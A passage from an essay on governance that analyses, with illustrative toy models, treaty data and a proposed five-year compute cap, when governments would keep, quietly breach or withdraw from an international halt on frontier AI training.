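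Chance alone could produce the pattern. If a factor has nothing to do with the results and someone marks two of the six cases as favourable at random, the marks will fall on exactly the two kept cases one time in 15. With four such factors, at least one will match about 24 percent of the time. The true figure is higher, because anyone who sorts the cases already knows how they ended. If Britain had defended the pound successfully, historians would probably describe the cost of leaving as prohibitive.

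Whether a case counts as a success depends on when it is judged. In 2005 China looked like a clear success for outside rules, and Japan honoured its naval limits until they expired. The six cases are also famous ones, remembered because a prime minister fell or a currency crashed. The list leaves out governments that considered an outside rule and refused to sign, as well as dull agreements that everyone has obeyed for decades. Only the London treaty involved military rivalry, and a prime minister was shot in that case.

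## Estimating when a government will stay, breach quietly or withdraw

Britain could keep to the exchange rate mechanism in 1990 but not in 1992, although the rule had not changed. The condition for staying in an agreement, (1 − c)B < E + V, describes only one moment, so it cannot explain why a leader who complies in January gives up in July. Letting the condition's terms vary from month to month gives a rough way to estimate how long a halt would last and which changes to the rule would prolong it.

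### A halt month by month

Take a leader who values a halt at V = 10. If the leader took all the blame, the halt would cost B = 12 + 3t at home in month t, because idle data centres run up debts and firms step up their lobbying. Cover starts at 0.6 and shrinks as opponents keep reminding people who signed the rule, so c = 0.6 − 0.05t. Leaving openly costs E = 8. All these numbers are invented, and 0.6 is far more cover than the survey experiments found. The leader weighs things up once a month and stays as long as

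(1 − c)B − V ≤ E.

Without a rule, this leader never orders a halt, because B starts at 12 and the halt is worth only 10. Under the rule, the leader bears 4.8 at the start. By month 5, cover has fallen to 0.35 and B has risen to 27, so the leader bears 17.55. Subtracting the halt's value leaves 7.55, slightly less than the exit cost, so the leader stays. In month 6 the difference is 11, which exceeds the exit cost, and the leader leaves.

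| Situation | Leader leaves in month |
|---|---|
| No cover (c = 0) | 3 |
| Fading cover | 6 |
| Constant cover of 0.6 | 12 |
| Fading cover, exit cost raised to 15 | 8 |
| Backlash (c = −0.25) | 1 |
| Fading cover, and V falls to 2 in month 4 because the rival seems to be cheating | 4 |

The excuse adds three months to the halt if it fades and nine if it holds, while nearly doubling the exit cost adds two. The excuse's larger effect depends on cover starting at 0.6. If cover stays at 0.1, closer to what the Kenyan survey suggested, the leader leaves in month 3, the same as with no cover. Raising the exit cost to 15 then delays the departure to month 6. A designer who doubts that the excuse will work should therefore focus on raising the exit cost.

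Suspicion of a rival removes most of the leader's reason to halt, because it lowers the halt's value from 10 to 2. The leader bears 14.4 in month 4, which it would tolerate at the higher value but not at the lower one. To keep a suspicious leader in the halt, the exit cost would have to be at least 12.4 in month 4 and 19 by month 6.

When the leader leaves also depends heavily on how fast blame grows. If B rose by 1 a month instead of 3, the leader would leave in month 7 without cover, month 10 with fading cover and month 34 with constant cover. Letting companies keep selling their existing models would slow that growth.

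### What the model leaves out

The model has one leader, who never loses office. Suppose a successor who values the halt at −4 takes over in month 5. Even with cover of 0.8, the net cost would be 9.4, so the successor would withdraw at once.

The leader also considers only the current month. A leader who knew the halt would end in month 7 might stay through month 6 rather than incur the exit cost to leave a few weeks early. If the leader expected the halt to last for years, they might leave in month 2, before losing more support. A short halt with a fixed end may therefore hold better than the table suggests, and an open-ended one worse.

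The model omits involuntary defection, in which someone other than the leader ends the halt, as when Congress refuses to fund enforcement. It also doesn't let firms respond to what they see. If they notice that a leader is close to giving up, they will probably lobby harder, and B will rise sharply.

Nobody can measure V, B and E on a common scale, so the numbers of months mean little on their own. Comparing rows is more useful, but it assumes that a designer can change one term at a time. A higher exit cost would probably raise cover as well, so the table may understate the effect of raising the exit cost.

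### When cheating is cheaper than leaving

A leader who finds the halt too burdensome can also stay in the agreement and quietly stop applying it. Let p be the chance that other governments find out. If they do, the government bears the exit cost E plus, say, 12 more for having lied, so a quiet breach has an expected cost of p(E + 12). The leader cheats once this is less than both the net cost of complying and the cost of leaving. With fading cover and the other numbers unchanged, the results are as follows.

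| Chance of discovery | Exit cost 8 | Exit cost 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Quiet breach in month 4 | Quiet breach in month 4 |
| 30 percent | Quiet breach in month 5 | Quiet breach in month 6 |
| 50 percent | Open withdrawal in month 6 | Quiet breach in month 7 |

When discovery is unlikely, a higher penalty for withdrawing does not delay cheating. When the chance of discovery is 50%, the higher penalty leads a government that would have withdrawn openly to breach secretly a month later instead. Other governments might well prefer the withdrawal, because they would know about it. A rule that punishes withdrawal more heavily therefore also needs better inspection.

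In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) gives a similar warning about treaties in general. Easy exit encourages governments to sign and to promise more, but they may then leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and their partners will invest less in complying. If exit is too hard, governments may refuse to sign, or break the treaty when complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

Helfer also objects to treating withdrawal and breach as the same kind of defection. Withdrawal is lawful and public, and a government that withdraws gives up its seat at meetings and its access to the treaty's dispute procedure, while one that cheats keeps both. Withdrawal does not excuse earlier violations, so a member that trained a forbidden model in month 4 and withdrew in month 6 would still have broken the law and would still have the model.

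A government can breach a treaty while remaining on its membership list. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but Boris Yeltsin admitted as Russia's president that Moscow had violated it, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A government can also stop participating without withdrawing. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, alleging American violations.

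### How often governments leave

Between 1945 and 2004, by Helfer's count, governments ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a government left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average, far more often than most international lawyers had assumed.

The departures came from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member, and 14 percent of those concluded in the first five years after the war had done so. In some cases a foreign ministry was only dropping an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a newer one, so the count is weak evidence of how often governments abandon a treaty that hurts them.

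The fullest data on withdrawals from international organisations come from *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). The paper records 387 withdrawals among 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Around 90 percent of threats to withdraw were not carried out, and governments later returned in about half of the cases where they did leave.

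Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain this by treating withdrawal as a last attempt to bargain. A government is more likely to leave when its preferences have drifted from those of the other members, or when its power is declining and it therefore expects to bargain from a weaker position later. A rising country can wait. Donald Trump's 2018 threat to leave the Universal Postal Union fits this account. He obtained lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ran out.

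Populism and nationalism do not consistently predict withdrawal. Governments are also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to add penalties to a halt rule. But governments that could not accept tough enforcement may never have joined those organisations.

If declining power makes governments more likely to leave an AI agreement, the leading country may be the most likely to leave. Under a cap on computing power, its companies would lose their hardware advantage while followers caught up through better algorithms. Its government's position would weaken each month, so it might prefer to bargain early. This is only an analogy, because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas measured national power in general.

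Overall withdrawal rates probably make a halt look safer than it would be. Helfer left out treaties between two countries, where departures are much more common and a single one ends the agreement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted only organisations with at least three members, but a halt rule might have a hundred members and still depend on two of them. They found that an organisation is more likely to collapse when founding members leave. Rejoining a halt would also achieve less than rejoining a health agency, for example, where a returning country resumes its contributions, because it would not undo the damage from a new model trained in the meantime.

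### Why good compliance may mean little

In the 1990s a group of scholars observed that governments mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement. They concluded that violations usually come from vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and that help and transparency work better than punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that governments generally comply with very little enforcement, but rejected these conclusions.

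Governments usually sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Such treaties have been compared to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75 percent and switches to easier pieces. A school board member who hears it make as few mistakes as an orchestra in another district, and doesn't notice that the pieces are easier, wrongly concludes that rehearsals make no difference.

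Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a government would have done without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. Threatening two periods of punishment is enough to support a cut of 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

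The exact figure depends on assumptions about tariffs, but the reasoning suggests that a halt would be hard to sustain. An AI halt rule would ask companies to give up nearly all their largest training runs, which is about as deep a restriction as a rule can impose. The equivalent of punishing a breach by returning to high tariffs would be returning to the AI race. If the model carries over, that threat would not be enough on its own, and members would also need to threaten to take away something else, such as trade or access to chips.

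Compliance before the trigger is even weaker evidence. A government could comply perfectly with a halt rule for five years without stopping a single training run, because no model had yet met the condition. It would also comply with a cap set higher than any run that companies were planning. It is more useful to compare the cap with companies' plans on the day the government signs.

The older view is still partly useful. A country's regulator may fail to stop a training run because it cannot hire people who understand one, and lending that country inspectors would help more than punishing it. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise also argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating whether or not punishment follows. That holds for the quiet breach above, where a greater chance of discovery delayed cheating in every case.

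### The reward for leaving first

Governments could also abandon a halt that all of them want. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) argues that a conditional pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other, because each has to slow down without knowing whether its rival has. The table shows how little suspicion that could take, using invented values for what each outcome is worth to one of two governments.

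| | Rival stays | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Government stays | 10 | −20 |
| Government leaves | 6 | 0 |

This government's best outcome is the joint halt, so it would stay if it were certain that its rival would. But being left behind is so bad that it will leave if it thinks the chance of its rival leaving is more than one in six. The rival reasons the same way and knows it is under suspicion, which gives both governments another reason to leave.

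The pressure to leave first is stronger in AI than in trade, because a country can use a better model to speed up work on the next one, so a month gained early may be worth several later. If that raises the value of leaving first from 6 to 8, the government leaves once it thinks the rival is more than about 9 percent likely to leave.

Inspection has the opposite effect. If reliable inspectors would report a forbidden run within weeks, the government could restart its training before it had fallen far behind. If its loss from being left behind fell from 20 to 5, for example, it would stay unless it put the chance of the rival's departure above 44 percent.

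The institute's article casts doubt on whether anyone can supply such inspection, since data, algorithms and talent are spread across the world and nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. This is a good argument against a rule based on capabilities alone, but a weaker one against a cap on computing power, because large groups of chips need buildings and electricity that inspectors can find. The article argues instead for restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force. A halt will never be such a restraint, because its benefit depends heavily on whether others stop.

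The race also makes threatening to withdraw riskier. When Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, the other members could spend the waiting period negotiating. If an American president threatened to leave a halt, Chinese officials would have reason to prepare for new training runs that week, even if they thought the threat was a bluff. American inspectors might then report the preparations, and the president could end up leaving without having really intended to.

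### Escape clauses and the excuse

An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend part of an agreement without breaking or leaving it. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) explains why almost every trade agreement has one. Leaders cannot foresee how strongly industries will press for protection, so without a clause, sudden pressure can push them into involuntary defection. The clause lets a government instead raise a trade barrier for a limited time, accept a penalty and return with its reputation intact. Its partners accept this because they may need the clause themselves.

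In one model, agreements with escape clauses achieve more cooperation and last longer. They are also easier to conclude, because governments haggle less over terms they can adjust later. If the penalty for using the clause is too low, governments use it all the time and the agreement does little, but if it is too high, they abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes severe. Trade rules make a government that uses the main escape clause compensate the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments can often avoid this by accusing foreign exporters of unfair pricing, which carries a smaller penalty.

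A clause of this kind would weaken the leader's excuse. When a president says "the rule leaves me no choice", critics will reply that the rule has a clause for this situation. In the month-by-month example, suppose this objection halves the starting cover to 0.3. The leader's patience then runs out in month 4 instead of month 6. If using the clause once takes 9 off B, and the price is low enough, the leader can again hold on until month 6, but this only makes up for the harm the clause did to the excuse.

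The result is better if the other members must approve each use of the clause. The leader can still say truthfully that others make the decision, so cover starts at 0.6 as before. Using the clause in month 6 then postpones departure to month 8. But a rival would have little reason to approve a pause in another country's halt.

It also matters more for AI than for trade which rules the clause suspends, because a government can remove a temporary tariff but cannot undo a training run. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Cold War negotiations on nuclear missiles, produced agreements with no escape clauses. One possible reason is that missiles built during a suspension would remain afterwards. An escape clause for a halt would do less harm if it relaxed a restriction that governments could tighten again, such as a limit on new services that use existing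 models, and left the ban on large training runs in place.

### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examines how limits on AI would end, which most proposals cover in far less detail than the limits themselves. He assumes a cap on computing power like Scher and colleagues', signed by the NATO countries and China, with some less capable states outside. The cap would slow AI development without stopping it, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. He also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips. A great power would then stay in the agreement mainly to protect its reputation, which is worth most if countries with and without advanced AI continue to trade profitably. Finke is not sure that they would.

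He examined the exit provisions of a range of treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them specifies a condition under which the treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending limits on AI mainly by whether they track the real danger, and then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the final months preparing to expand. The absence of AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could deliberately cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it about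 which risks matter.

He would postpone the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the members would have to accept them. If the members could not agree on any conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

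Finke borrows this design from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to research the problem and left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. He reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later.

A member could also leave early if it cited extraordinary events and gave four months' notice. The notice period is meant to free members in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about 4 months, so Finke chooses 4.

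That notice period is short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. Finke adds that its length is based on the assumptions that members cannot predict or prevent an outsider's purchase of chips and that construction does not get faster.

There is also a case for longer notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that withdrawal clauses attract members because they insure a government against changed circumstances, and because a long wait protects it from sudden opportunism by others. Finke's four months are chosen as insurance against an outsider. They offer less protection against another member, which can give notice and then spend the four months hiring staff and preparing data without breaking the cap. The remaining members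 would have the same four months to prepare, though, which reduces the reward for leaving first.

Governments could also use the clause outside the scenario that Finke designed it for. Helfer points out that arms control treaties generally let the departing state decide whether events are extraordinary. A leader worn down by AI firms could therefore cite a foreign data centre while leaving for domestic reasons. Leaving lawfully would also harm a government's reputation less than cheating, and reputational harm is almost the only penalty for leaving in Finke's scenario.

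In the month-by-month example, a leader without cover would stay in the halt for five years only if B grew by no more than 0.1 a month, one-thirtieth of the rate assumed there. With constant cover of 0.6, B could grow by up to 0.55 a month. Finke's cap might be mild enough to meet such a condition, since companies could keep improving their models beneath it, but a full stop on frontier AI almost certainly would not.

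Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed departures from other treaties. Many governments, for example, still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Washington treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it. Omitting the clause also would not physically stop a country from leaving. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization, which had no such clause, and later returned.

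### Warning signs

A government that breaches quietly will try to look compliant, so outsiders usually have to rely on indirect evidence. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign of quiet breach | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reports to inspectors arrive late or become vaguer | The new agency is short of staff |
| More and more training counts as safety research or defence work | Researchers have moved to the only work still allowed |
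| The agency finds violations but fines nobody, or its senior posts stay empty | Its first cases are still in preparation |
| Data centres use more electricity than their declared work needs | Customers are using existing models more |
| Companies keep hiring specialists in large training runs | They expect the halt to end soon |
| Rival companies and employees stop complaining | There is nothing to complain about |

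Late paperwork by itself is weak evidence that a government will breach or withdraw. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, and by that September only 57 of the 194 parties had done so. A change in a government's punctuality matters more than its usual record. If a government reported on time for a year and then began to miss deadlines just as its companies' debts came due, inspectors should look more closely.

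Governments give more warning of withdrawal than of quiet breach, because many of them are still trying to bargain. One sign is that a government asks for changes, loses the vote and asks again, as Japan did before it left the International Whaling Commission. Other signs are that the government votes alone more often, its officials stop proposing improvements and start questioning the rule's legitimacy, a serious candidate for office promises to leave, and companies sign contracts for computing power that begin just after the earliest date the country could be free of the rule.

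An estimate can start from the rate at which governments carry out threats to withdraw. If about 10 percent of threats lead to withdrawal, the odds after a threat are 1 to 9. Suppose there is also a second sign, such as a draft law repealing the domestic ban, that is three times as common among governments that go on to leave as among those that do not. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance. Another sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 50 percent if the two signs were independent, but they often are not. The 10 percent starting figure is probably too low for a halt because of the reward for leaving first.

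The formal notice usually adds little information, since most run to two or three paragraphs and give no reasons. It starts a waiting period, though, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the other members not to treat the departure as settled. In an AI halt, they could use the time to offer inspections of a suspected site or a looser cap. A government that cancels its notice may still leave later. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then cancelled the notice just before it expired. When it withdrew in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the old notice was left. A halt rule should require a government that cancels its notice and later changes its mind to start the full period again.
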